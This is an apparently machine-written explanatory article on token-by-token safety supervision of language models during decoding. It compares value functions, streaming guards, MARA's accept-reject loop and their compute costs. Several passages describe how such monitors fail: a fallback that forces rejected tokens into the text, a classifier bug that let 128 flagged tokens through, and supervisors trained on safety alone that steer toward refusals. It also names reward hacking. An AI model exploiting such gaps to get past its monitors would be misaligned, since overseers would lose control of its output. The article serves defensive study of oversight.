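# Checking every token during decoding: what dense supervision costs and when sparse checks suffice

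## How a supervisor checks a language model token by token

Decoding-time supervision controls a language model while it is writing. The language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A second model reads the text as it grows and can accept the next token, replace it or end the response. The language model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

Developers can also make a model's output safer by training the model further or by checking the finished response. Further training is expensive, and *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers must repeat it whenever the objective or the model changes. Many chat products show text as the model generates it, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) says that waiting until the end to check a response leaves users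 more exposed to harmful partial output. Supervision during decoding avoids both problems but requires running a second model repeatedly.

Here, the base model is whichever model writes the response, although much of the literature uses the term only for a model that has not yet had instruction training. The supervisor is the second model, and a candidate is a possible next token that has not yet been added to the text.

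### Writing one token at a time

Given a prompt and the text so far, the base model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds more than 20,000 entries. The decoding program then picks one. It may take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It appends the choice to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. One such run is a forward pass, so a response of 100 tokens takes 100 passes. The name for this procedure is autoregressive decoding, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

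P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and the y's are the response tokens. Every token becomes input to all later passes, so changing one word can change the rest of the response.

Rereading the whole text at each pass would be wasteful. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and later tokens draw on them. In a model that reads only from left to right, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives. The program can therefore store them, in what engineers call the key-value cache, and compute only the newest token's share. Take a prompt of 50 tokens and a response of 100. Without the cache the model processes 50 tokens, then 51, and so on up to 149, which adds up to 9,950. With the cache it processes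 149. Each new token still has to consult all the stored entries, so passes do get somewhat slower as the text grows, but the saving is very large. (The "value" in this cache has nothing to do with the value function below.)

### Three forms of supervisor

A **value function** estimates how the response will end. It takes the prompt and the text so far, and it returns the score that the finished response would get on average if the base model completed it alone. When the score is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, that average is a probability, which is how Einbinder and colleagues define it:

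V(x, y₁ … y_t) = P(the finished response is safe | x, y₁ … y_t)

One could estimate V by having the base model complete the same opening 100 times and counting the safe endings. Doing this at every token would take too much computation, so developers train a network to predict V. They commonly have a judge label finished responses, then give every opening of a response the label of the whole. Einbinder and colleagues trained a three-layer network this way on the base model's hidden states (its internal activations), using 5,000 prompts with 16 to 24 responses each. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, object that this method gives all openings of a response the same target, whatever each contributed. They require only that the predictions match the final score on average over the response. Their value model is as large as the base model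 itself, so each check takes much more computation than one with a three-layer network.

The value before a token is the average of the values after each candidate token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Suppose one of two candidates has probability 0.8 and leads to a value of 0.95, and the other has probability 0.2 and leads to 0.45. The value beforehand is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85. A supervisor that refuses the weaker candidate raises this value to 0.95. If both candidates led to 0.85, refusing either would change nothing, which is the basic reason to suspect that many checks are unnecessary.

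Two candidate tokens can both be harmless in themselves but lead to very different responses. Einbinder and colleagues print two responses to a question about opening every fire hydrant in town. They are identical up to a warning that tampering is illegal "without", where one continues with "permission" and the other, the supervised one, with "authorization". The first goes on to give a step-by-step guide, and their judge labelled it unsafe. The second advises against the idea. This is a single hand-picked case, and the supervisor kept working after that word, but it shows the purpose of a value function, which is to judge a token by its likely continuation.

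A **guard model** labels text as safe or unsafe. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe as the base model produces it, and the surrounding software decides whether to interrupt. Some guards are separate language models, while others are small classifiers on the base model's hidden states. *NExT-Guard* (2026) scores several such systems by a strict rule, under which one alarm at any token marks the whole response as unsafe. Because a guard of this kind mostly judges text that has already been written, it would give little warning at the word "permission" and more a sentence or two later.

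An **aligned model**, meaning one trained to follow instructions and answer safely, can supervise a base model by supplying tokens of its own instead of judging the base model's. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) pairs large pretrained models with aligned models 7 to 14 times smaller. Whenever the large model's most probable token falls below a set probability (0.3 or 0.4 in the main experiments), the small model supplies the next word, and the large model continues from there. The method needs no new training, but it assumes, without comparing the two models' words, that the small model's is better at those points.

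### What can follow a rejection

The mildest response to a rejected token is to try another candidate. Value-filtered decoding (Einbinder and colleagues) resamples from the base model until a candidate's estimated value reaches a threshold, while *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries candidates from most to least probable. If every candidate fails, the first method uses the one with the highest value and the second uses the last on its list, so a rejected token can still enter the text.

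Substitution, as in *Nudging*, inserts the supervisor's own token without a search. Stopping ends the response or switches to a fixed refusal. Guard models usually intervene by stopping, but Einbinder and colleagues note that a classifier that blocks a response does not determine what the reader should get instead.

Rollback deletes tokens already written and resumes from an earlier point. It is simple to implement because the program discards the deleted tokens' cache entries and the earlier entries remain valid. It is the only one of these measures that can repair a mistake noticed late and still let the response continue. If the product streams text, however, the reader may already have seen the deleted tokens.

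What a supervisor can change matters when it checks less often. If it can change only the next token, it cannot go back to a position it skipped and must continue from whatever the base model wrote there.

### Checks are not interventions

Suppose a supervisor checks every token in a 100-token response and changes 8 of them. The check rate, the share of tokens at which the supervisor runs, is 100%. The intervention rate, the share at which supervision changes what the base model would have written, is 8%. Checks are dense in this system, but interventions are sparse. If a rule sends only 20 of the 100 positions to the supervisor, and the supervisor changes the same 8 tokens, the check rate falls to 20% and the intervention rate stays at 8%.

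The two rates have different drawbacks. Checks take computation and add delay. Interventions move the text away from what the base model would have said, and may lose the helpfulness or style that made the model worth using. Hu and colleagues raise both objections to supervising every token. Einbinder and colleagues are mainly concerned with interventions, especially on responses that would have been safe anyway. In one of their examples, the unsupervised response to a request about making Molotov cocktails was safe, but the supervised response was unsafe after a change of wording.

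A paper that describes its method as sparse or selective may therefore have reduced either rate, or both.

| Method | Where the supervisor runs | What is sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Value-filtered decoding (Einbinder and colleagues) | Every token | Interventions |
| Sparse junction steering (Hu and colleagues) | 20% to 80% of tokens, depending on the setting | Checks and interventions |
| *Nudging* (Fei and colleagues) | About 10% of tokens | Checks and interventions |

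The published figures also require careful comparison, because the papers count different things. Einbinder and colleagues count responses, so a safe response counts once toward their rate of unnecessary intervention whether it has one filtered token or thirty. Counting responses can give a much higher rate than counting tokens. If a supervisor altered 1% of tokens, independently of one another, about 63% of 100-token responses would contain at least one alteration.

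Hu and colleagues count steered tokens, the positions where the value model reweighted the base model's probabilities. Sampling from the reweighted probabilities often yields the token the base model would have written anyway. Their figure of 20% to 80% is a check rate in the sense used here, and only an upper bound on the intervention rate.

The check rate also doesn't show how many candidates the supervisor evaluates at each position. A supervisor that redraws after a rejection evaluates at least two candidates at that position, and Einbinder and colleagues allow up to 40. In the 100-token example, eight rejections with one successful redraw each would bring the total to 108 evaluations, but the check rate would still be 100%.

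### Entropy, a cheap signal of uncertainty

To skip positions sensibly, a system needs some hint of where the supervisor would matter, and the hint has to cost less than the check. The base model's own probabilities are already available at every step. Entropy condenses them into one number that measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

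The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, but suppose only four have any real chance. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model might give them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which makes the entropy about 0.17 with natural logarithms. After "My advice would be to", the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy about 1.28. The entropy would be zero if one token had all the probability, and about 1.39 if the four were equally likely.

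Hu and colleagues use entropy as a gate, the rule that decides at each token whether supervision applies. They run the value model only where entropy exceeds a threshold. *Nudging* uses the top probability alone, a related but coarser measure. A distribution with two tokens at 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69, while one with a single token at 0.5 and fifty others at 0.01 each has an entropy of 2.65. An entropy rule can separate these two cases, which a rule based on the top probability treats alike.

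Neither number measures harm, because a base model can put almost all its probability on one next token in the middle of dangerous instructions and can spread it over several tokens when harmless synonyms would fit equally well.

### Early history

The basic loop is older than today's chat models. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used a language model of 345 million parameters to score all candidate tokens from a model more than four times its size, mostly to control sentiment, topic and toxicity. This raised generation time from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a predictor to estimate from an unfinished text how likely the finished one was to have a wanted attribute, such as formality. They multiplied each candidate's probability by that estimate, but only for the 200 most probable candidates. In *Controlled Decoding from Language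 Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved that multiplying each candidate's probability by an exponential of its value gives the best trade-off between expected score and drift from the base model. Their standard version calls the scorer once for every token, although they also tried scoring whole blocks.

### The scheduling question

Someone who deploys such a loop has to decide how many checks to run and where, and has to know what is lost by skipping the rest. In the 100-token example, the supervisor would have accepted 92 tokens unchanged, so skipping those checks would not have affected the response. But it is hard to identify those 92 tokens without running the supervisor on them. A gate has to select which tokens to check using signals that take less compute, such as entropy or position in the response. Skipping a needed check is a worse error than running an unneeded one,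 because it may let through the token after which the response turns unsafe, while an unneeded check only adds a little time.

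## Running an accept-reject check on every token

Dense supervision is the baseline for judging any schedule that skips checks. One of the simplest dense systems is MARA (Micro token-level Accept-Reject Aligning), which Zhang and colleagues built around a very small supervisor that outputs only "accept" or "reject".

### From shortlist to token

MARA goes through four steps at each position of the response.

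1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities and the program draws up a shortlist. Two limits apply together: top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Zhang and colleagues set k to 50 and p to 0.95.
2. The program sorts the shortlist from the most to the least probable token.
3. The supervisor judges the first candidate. If it accepts, the program adds the token to the response and moves on to the next position.
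4. If it rejects, the program strikes the candidate off the list and the supervisor judges the next one. When only one candidate remains, the program accepts it regardless of the supervisor's output.

The supervisor is a three-layer network that classifies the hidden state the base model produces after processing the prompt, the response so far and the candidate. The appendix lists layer sizes of 4,096, 1,024 and 256. A network that narrows 4,096 inputs to 1,024 and then to 256 has about 4.5 million weights, close to the 4 million that Zhang and colleagues report for supervising a model with 8 billion parameters.

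If a₁, a₂ and so on are the supervisor's probabilities of accepting each candidate in turn, the chance that candidate k enters the response is

P(candidate k) = a_k × (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − a_{k−1})

with a set to 1 for the last candidate. The base model's own probabilities do not appear in this formula. They determine which tokens make the shortlist and in what order the supervisor meets them, but the size of the gap between one candidate and the next has no direct effect on the choice.

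### Training on whole-response scores

Zhang and colleagues had no labels for individual tokens. They used reinforcement learning, which treats each acceptance or rejection as a move in a game and delivers the main score when the response is complete. Two existing scoring models supply that score, one rating helpfulness (R) and one rating harm (C):

reward = α_r × R − α_c × C

The two weights are equal for base models from the Llama family. For Mistral models, which the paper found already tended to favour safety over helpfulness, helpfulness has twice the weight of safety.

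Every decision also carries a penalty for drifting from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution q has moved from another distribution p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

The penalty is zero when the two agree. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by 0.1 and subtract it from the reward to stop the supervisor from raising its score with unnatural text, a failure known as reward hacking. When they varied the multiplier from 0.01 to 1, training converged to similar helpfulness and harm scores each time. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that the penalty has little influence on the final supervisor, since the shortlist already keeps improbable tokens out.

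A score given at the end of a response provides weak guidance for early decisions. The training discount factor of 0.99 reduces the weight of later rewards by 1% per decision. The final score counts at about 37% of its full weight for a decision 100 steps before the end, and at less than 1% for a decision 500 steps before the end. Responses in training could run to 512 tokens, and each rejection adds another step.

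The trained network therefore differs from a value function. Its output is a choice that tended to earn reward during training, and training does not ensure that an acceptance probability of 0.8 means the response has an 80% chance of ending safely.

### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested MARA on seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, four from the Llama family and three versions of Mistral-7B. The prompts came from three datasets of sensitive or harmful requests: 199 from PKU-SafeRLHF, 700 from BeaverTails and 488 from HarmfulQA. PKU-SafeRLHF also supplied the training data.

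For each prompt, the supervised response wins if it scores higher than the same model's unsupervised response on both helpfulness and harmlessness, loses if it scores lower on both, and ties otherwise. The preference rate is the number of wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts. Llama 3-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF had 93 wins, 80 ties and 26 losses, which gives (93 − 26) / 199, or 33.67%.

| Average gain over the unsupervised model, in points | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
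|---|---|---|---|
| Four Llama models | 37.8 | 33.4 | 52.3 |
| Three Mistral models | 10.89 | 15.91 | 8.81 |
| All seven | 26.28 | 25.88 | 33.64 |

All 21 combinations of model and dataset show a gain, but some gains are too small to rely on. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Mistral-7B-v0.2 had 43 wins and 34 losses, a gain of 4.52 points, which is about the same size as the sampling error of 4 to 5 points for 199 prompts. The Llama gains are much larger than the sampling error.

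The comparisons have two larger limitations. The scoring models that decided them also supplied the reward in training, so the results show that the supervisor learned to raise those scores, not that an independent judge would find the responses better. The preference rate also doesn't measure how often responses are safe, because a response that became more helpful and more dangerous counts as a tie. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of responses was unsafe before and after supervision.

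MARA was also compared with three other alignment methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) retrain the base model on human preferences, while Aligner leaves the base model unchanged and uses a second language model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite its answers. Averaged over all models and datasets, MARA led RLHF by 18.65 points and DPO by 12.59. It led Aligner by 5.60 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 4.37 on BeaverTails but trailed it by 1.76 on HarmfulQA. The paper's introduction gives larger margins of 31.8, 18.8 and 8.8 points, from a separate test with one base model and two other training datasets.

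Zhang and colleagues report that MARA generates 31.41 tokens per second and Aligner 20.63, making MARA about 52% faster. They do not report the base model's speed without supervision in the paper or its appendix, so readers cannot calculate how much MARA slows generation, which is the number they would want most when choosing a checking schedule.

A supervisor trained on one base model can work with another, though less well. The supervisor trained on Llama 3.1-8B produced gains of 27 to 45 points on Llama 3-8B and 2 to 17 points on the Mistral models. The supervisor trained on Mistral-7B-v0.3 produced a gain of only 1.51 points on PKU-SafeRLHF when paired with Llama 3.1-8B. Mistral-7B-v0.3 with its own supervisor gained 9.05 points on PKU-SafeRLHF in these transfer results but 17.09 in the main results, a discrepancy that is unexplained.

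### A safety-only reward makes responses less helpful

Zhang and colleagues retrained the supervisor with different weights on helpfulness and harm to see how the reward shapes it. They ran this test on the three Mistral models. The figures below are wins minus losses, in points, for Mistral-7B-v0.3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness and harm also scored separately.

| Reward used in training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Both (preference rate) |
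|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | +29.65 | −9.05 | +10.55 |
| Safety only | −39.70 | +65.83 | +13.07 |
| Equal weights | −31.66 | +54.27 | +11.56 |
| Helpfulness counted double | −17.39 | +50.75 | +17.09 |

The safety-only reward raised harmlessness and lowered helpfulness in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B-v0.2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness fell by 91.96 points and the preference rate ended slightly below zero. A supervisor can earn a high safety score by steering towards refusals. The win condition was designed in response to this behaviour, which had been seen in aligned models given adversarial prompts.

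The helpfulness-only reward instead made responses less safe in all nine combinations. Checking every token therefore does not by itself protect against unsafe responses, because the same loop with the same network can make responses more or less safe depending on the reward.

The bottom row of the table is the setting used for the main Mistral results. Its preference rate of +17.09 combines a large gain in harmlessness with a loss of helpfulness. On HarmfulQA, the same setting lowered helpfulness by 42.62 points.

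### Which candidates the supervisor accepts

Zhang and colleagues recorded how far down the shortlist the supervisor went before accepting a token. With Llama 3.2-1B on PKU-SafeRLHF, 65.9% to 74.0% of accepted tokens were the first candidate, depending on k and p, and more than 95% were among the first three. Longer shortlists moved some acceptances from the first candidate to the second and third. Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 showed the same pattern.

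The MARA paper concludes that MARA has learned to concentrate its safety decisions in a small group of tokens. The ranks alone cannot support that conclusion, because checking candidates in order produces a similar pattern without any learning. A supervisor that accepted each candidate at random with 70% probability would take the first candidate 70% of the time, the second 21% and the third 6.3%, so 97.3% of its acceptances would be among the first three.

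The ranks give a rough idea of how often MARA changes the text. If the base model would otherwise decode greedily, the intervention rate is 26% to 34.1%, so MARA intervenes densely as well as checking densely. If the base model would otherwise sample, the intervention rate is unknown, since sampling also picks second and third candidates fairly often. Any token other than the first candidate takes at least two evaluations, so MARA evaluates an average of at least 1.26 to 1.34 candidates per token.

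### Four selection rules on the same four tokens

Ordered acceptance is one of several ways to turn a supervisor's scores into a choice of token. A small invented example makes the differences visible. A user has asked how to get into a locked car, and the response so far is "You can". The base model has four candidates:

| Candidate | Base model's probability | Value (chance of a safe response) |
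|---|---|---|
| use | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| call | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| ask | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| wait | 0.05 | 0.95 |

"Use" is the most probable word and the most likely to lead into break-in instructions. Without supervision, the average value after sampling this token is 0.64.

MARA uses **ordered acceptance**. For comparison, this example sets the acceptance probabilities equal to the values in the table, although MARA's network learns something different. "Use" enters the response with probability 0.30. "Call" needs a rejection and then an acceptance, so its probability is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. "Ask" needs two rejections and then an acceptance, which gives 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.056, and "wait" gets the remaining 0.014 by forced acceptance. If the supervisor instead accepts a token whenever its value is at least 0.7 and rejects it otherwise, it always rejects "use" and accepts "call".

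**A hard filter** removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others as they were. Einbinder and colleagues write it as

P′(v) = P(v) / Z if V(v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total base-model probability of the tokens that pass. With c at 0.7, "use" drops out and Z is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.60. Dividing by 0.60 gives 50% for "call", 41.7% for "ask" and 8.3% for "wait". Einbinder and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that exclude the failing tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

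**An exponential tilt** keeps every token but changes its weight:

P′(v) ∝ P(v) × exp(λ V(v))

This is the token-by-token rule of Mudgal and colleagues. The strength λ sets how much the score matters, with zero meaning no supervision. With λ at 2, the probabilities become 17.7% for "use", 44.1% for "call", 30.1% for "ask" and 8.1% for "wait". With λ at 10, the probability of "use" falls to 0.2%. It never reaches zero, and over 100 such positions, a 0.2% chance at each one gives about a 19% chance of writing at least one such token.

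**An additive score** is the rule of Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. The program takes the k most probable tokens, adds a weighted reward to the base model's output for each, and writes the token with the highest total:

s(v) = P(v) + w × r(v)

This example puts probabilities in the formula, as Einbinder and colleagues do when they compare ARGS with their own method, and uses the value as the reward. With w = 1, the totals are 0.70 for "use", 1.20 for "call", 1.05 for "ask" and 1.00 for "wait", so the rule always selects "call".

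| Rule | use | call | ask | wait | Average value | KL divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision, sampling | 40% | 30% | 25% | 5% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Ordered acceptance, random verdicts | 30% | 63% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Ordered acceptance, fixed verdicts (c = 0.7) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Hard filter (c = 0.7) | 0% | 50% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 0.86 | 0.51 |
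| Exponential tilt (λ = 2) | 17.7% | 44.1% | 30.1% | 8.1% | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Additive score (w = 1) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.20 |

In the table, the hard filter and the fixed-verdict version of ordered acceptance exclude the same token on the same evidence. The hard filter keeps the base model's remaining variety, while ordered acceptance reduces it to a single word and moves more than twice as far from the base model. Other settings would change these figures, so the table does not rank the rules.

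As Einbinder and colleagues show, the hard filter requires every token it writes to reach the threshold, whereas one can derive the exponential tilt by requiring only that the threshold hold on average. In this example, a tilt with λ at about 0.85 meets an average of 0.7 but still writes "use" 29% of the time, because the better candidates raise the average. The filter never writes "use", and it also comes with a bound on how often it disturbs safe responses.

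The additive score is the most sensitive to the units of the reward. In the example, any w below about 0.17 selects "use", one between 0.17 and 5 selects "call", and one above 5 selects "wait", however low that token's probability under the base model. Khanov and colleagues also found that the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and that the text became less coherent when w was too large. With a w of 1.5 and ten candidates, the average reward for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. The reward model was trained on comparisons of complete responses, but ARGS applies it to unfinished ones, so its score for a token does not estimate how the response will end.

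ARGS also has a sampling version, which draws a token with probability proportional to exp(s(v)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the draw is. With w and τ both at 1, "wait" would rise from 5% to 25%, because adding raw probabilities compresses the differences between common and rare tokens. If the first term of s(v) were the log probability, the formula would reduce to the exponential tilt over the shortlist, with λ equal to w.

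### Why ordered acceptance is not rejection sampling

MARA's procedure looks like rejection sampling, a textbook method for drawing from a restricted distribution. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use that method in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* to make models obey strict formats such as valid database queries. Rejection sampling draws a token from the base model's distribution, tests it and draws again if it fails. The first token to pass is an exact sample from the filtered distribution, and the expected number of draws is 1/Z, which is 1 / 0.60, or about 1.67, in the locked-car example.

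Einbinder and colleagues use this procedure to apply their hard filter without scoring the whole vocabulary. MARA tries tokens in a fixed order instead of drawing them at random, which changes the distribution. For example, "ask" is almost as probable as "call" and easily passes the threshold. Rejection sampling selects it 41.7% of the time, but MARA never reaches it when the verdicts are fixed.

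Lipkin and colleagues also describe an adaptive version of rejection sampling that removes each failed token and then draws at random from the rest. This method is exact, so removing rejected candidates is not what makes MARA inexact. In the example, "call" can be drawn first, with probability 0.30, or after a failed draw of "use", with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The total is 0.50, the same as under the hard filter.

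Ordered acceptance differs from rejection sampling even when the verdicts are random. If the program drew candidates from the base model and accepted each with the probabilities used above, it would write "use" 19% of the time, "call" 42%, "ask" 31% and "wait" 7%. Ordered acceptance with the same verdicts gave 30%, 63%, 5.6% and 1.4%. It favours tokens that are checked earlier, which here makes the most dangerous token, "use", more likely to be written.

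A supervisor could correct for the order by adjusting its acceptance probabilities. To reproduce the hard filter, it would have to reject "use" every time and accept "call" half the time, "ask" five times out of six and "wait" always. To reproduce the unsupervised base model, it would have to accept "use" 40% of the time and the other three at the same rates as for the filter. MARA's network could in principle learn such probabilities, and the drift penalty pushes it toward them. But "call" would then have an acceptance probability of 0.5 despite its value of 0.90, so anyone who used MARA's acceptance probability as a safety score, for instance to decide when the supervisor is confident, would be misled.

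If the supervisor never rejects a token, MARA always takes the first candidate, which is greedy decoding and not the base model's normal behaviour. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their unsupervised model was sampling or decoding greedily, and they should for a fair comparison of MARA with "no supervision".

### When the supervisor rejects every candidate

Zhang and colleagues say MARA must accept the last candidate to keep generation going. Suppose the response is already partway through dangerous instructions, and the four remaining candidates, from most to least probable, have values of 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.05. The supervisor rejects all four, so MARA writes the fourth, which is the least probable and in this case also the least safe. Einbinder and colleagues' fallback would write the candidate with the highest value, 0.30. The response would then be six times as likely to end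 safely, but it would still be unsafe 70% of the time.

The fallback matters because the theoretical case for a hard filter assumes it is never used. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the chance of a safe ending never drops below c if the values are exact and some candidate always passes. In fact, with exact values and no fallback, a hard filter would never complete an unsafe response. By definition, a complete response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so the final token can pass only if the response is safe.

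With exact values the fallback would rarely be necessary. Since the value before a token is the weighted average of the values after it, at least one next token must reach the threshold if the text so far does. That leaves three ways for a filter to run out of candidates:

- The prompt itself may start below the threshold, as a request for something harmful easily could.
- The estimated values may be wrong.
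- The search may miss the tokens that would pass. If these hold 5% of the probability, 40 random draws fail to find any of them about 13% of the time.

Once the text contains a failing token, the value is below the threshold. The averaging argument then no longer guarantees that any candidate will pass at the next position, so several fallbacks can occur in a row.

MARA lacks even this conditional guarantee, because its supervisor does not estimate a value or compare one to a threshold. Its fallback also applies much more often than the name suggests. If the base model gives one token a probability above 0.95, the top-p limit leaves only that token on the shortlist. Since it is also the last candidate, the program accepts it regardless of the supervisor's verdict. This happens after "The Eiffel Tower is in", with 97% on one token, and at any point in a set of harmful instructions where the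 next word is nearly certain.

This may partly explain another result in the appendix, where Zhang and colleagues tried different shortlist limits with Llama 3.1-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF. With p at 0.7, increasing k from 10 to 40 raised the gain only from 26.63 to 28.64 points. With k at 20, increasing p from 0.8 to 0.9 raised it from 28.64 to 45.23. They credit the greater diversity of longer shortlists. A higher p also leaves fewer positions with a single candidate, so the supervisor can affect the choice of token at more positions.

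Zhang and colleagues do not report how often forced acceptance occurs. Their charts of acceptance ranks would not show it, because they omit ranks that received less than 1% or 2% of acceptances, and a shortlist of one counts as an acceptance of the first candidate. We therefore can't assume that the supervisor approved every token in a MARA response. Anyone using such a system for safety should log each forced acceptance and count it as a failed check. Where the risk is serious, stopping the response or switching to a fixed refusal is safer than writing a token that the supervisor has just rejected.

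A program can also save a little computation by skipping the supervisor at the single-candidate positions. The verdict there cannot change the text, so the response stays exactly the same.

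## What each check costs in computation and delay

Skipping a check can save both computation and time, but it doesn't always save both. A supervisor that runs while the base model computes the next token adds computation but little delay, while one that must finish before the base model can continue adds both. The saving from a sparse schedule therefore depends on how the operator connects the two models.

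### When the base model waits for each verdict

In the simplest arrangement, a separate supervisor blocks the next token. The base model computes its probabilities, the program picks a candidate, and the base model then sits idle until the verdict arrives. The time for a whole response is

T = N × (b + r × k × s)

where N is the number of tokens, b the time of one base-model step, s the time of one check, r the check rate and k the average number of candidates tried at each checked position. A rejection costs only another check, because the base model's list of probabilities already contains the replacement.

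For example, at 20 ms per step, the base model alone needs 10 seconds to generate a response of 500 tokens. If each check also takes 20 ms and there are no rejections, so that k is 1, dense supervision raises the total to 20 seconds and a check rate of 20% raises it to 12. The lower check rate cuts the added time by 80%, from 10 seconds to 2, but the total time by only 40%.

It is fair to assume that the base model and the supervisor take equal time per token in a system like that of Hu and colleagues, whose value model is as large as the base model. With a supervisor that takes 2 ms, the same cut in checks would reduce the total from 11 seconds to 10.2, or 7%. With one that takes 60 ms, the total would fall from 40 seconds to 16, or 60%. It is therefore useful to measure both models' times before choosing a sparse schedule, since a fast supervisor leaves little time to save.

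Rejections make the saving slightly smaller. Suppose the supervisor rejects 40 of the 500 first candidates and accepts the second candidate each time. Dense supervision needs 540 evaluations and 20.8 seconds. A perfect gate that checks 100 positions, including all 40 with a rejection, needs 140 evaluations and 12.8 seconds. The check rate falls by 80%, but evaluations fall by only 74% because k rises from 1.08 to 1.4. A good gate concentrates checks where rejections happen, so using the dense system's k in the formula would underestimate the sparse system's evaluations and delay.

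### When the supervisor runs one token behind

A separate supervisor can also judge one token while the base model computes the next. If it checks every token, each step takes as long as the slower of the two models:

T ≈ N × max(b, s)

plus one last check at the end. With both at 20 ms, the 500-token response takes 10.02 seconds under dense supervision. A lower check rate would save almost no time, though it could still save computation.

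The drawback is that the base model starts each step before the verdict on the last token arrives, so after a rejection the program has to discard that step and start again with another candidate. At 20 ms per step, 40 rejections would add 0.8 seconds. If the guard can only stop the response, the program never has to redo a step. If the reader must never see a token before its verdict, the program can hold each token back for one step, or 20 ms in this example.

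The surrounding software also has to act promptly on a check's result. During a public test of the classifiers that Anthropic trained to block dangerous requests and answers, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response (Sharma et al., 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports timings for a 0.8-billion-parameter guard model designed to run one token behind. For each response token, the model estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe. On an otherwise idle H100, a data-centre GPU, a step took 22.2 ms for one response and 23.7 ms for 64 responses at once. Processing 64 responses together therefore reduces the computation time to 0.37 ms per token (23.7 / 64), but the delay for each response is still 23.7 ms.

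As Lenin and colleagues point out, the guard adds delay only when its step is longer than the base model's. If the base model takes 30 ms per step, the guard would add no delay. If it takes 20 ms, a 500-token response would take 11.85 seconds instead of 10, based on the guard's 64-response timing. The response would take 21.85 seconds if the base model had to wait for the guard to check each token before generating the next.

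A small guard is not necessarily fast. Most of the 22.2 ms is spent starting many small operations on the GPU, so checking 64 responses at once takes only 6.7% longer than checking one. Lenin and colleagues did not try recording these operations once and replaying them together, but they expect this would make checking a single response much faster.

The guard's step time also stays flat as the response grows. It was 22.6 ms after 128 response tokens, 22.2 ms after 512 and 22.8 ms after 1,024. Eighteen of its 24 layers pass a fixed-size summary from token to token, and only the other six keep a growing key-value cache. A guard made entirely of ordinary transformer layers would slow down somewhat on long responses.

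### When a classifier reads the base model's own states

A small classifier can read the internal states that the base model already computes, so the check doesn't need a second language model. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) timed this on six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Reading the states and applying a linear classifier took 0.35 to 0.69 ms. The paper did this once per prompt, where the added time is negligible. It gives 5 to 50 ms as the typical range for a decoding step, so a 0.38 ms check repeated at every token would equal less than 1% of a 50 ms step but almost 8% of a 5 ms step.

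A linear probe, a classifier that takes one weighted sum of a model's internal states, needs very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on a base model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe's advantage in measured time is smaller than this ratio because starting GPU operations and moving results also take time.

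Rejections are more expensive in this arrangement if the classifier needs the base model's state after the candidate. The base model must then process a candidate before the classifier can judge it. If the classifier accepts, nothing is lost, because the same pass produces the probabilities for the next token. If it rejects, the pass is wasted, and the base model must process another candidate from the same point. With c as the time of one classifier evaluation, the total becomes

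T = N × [b + r × (k × c + (k − 1) × b)]

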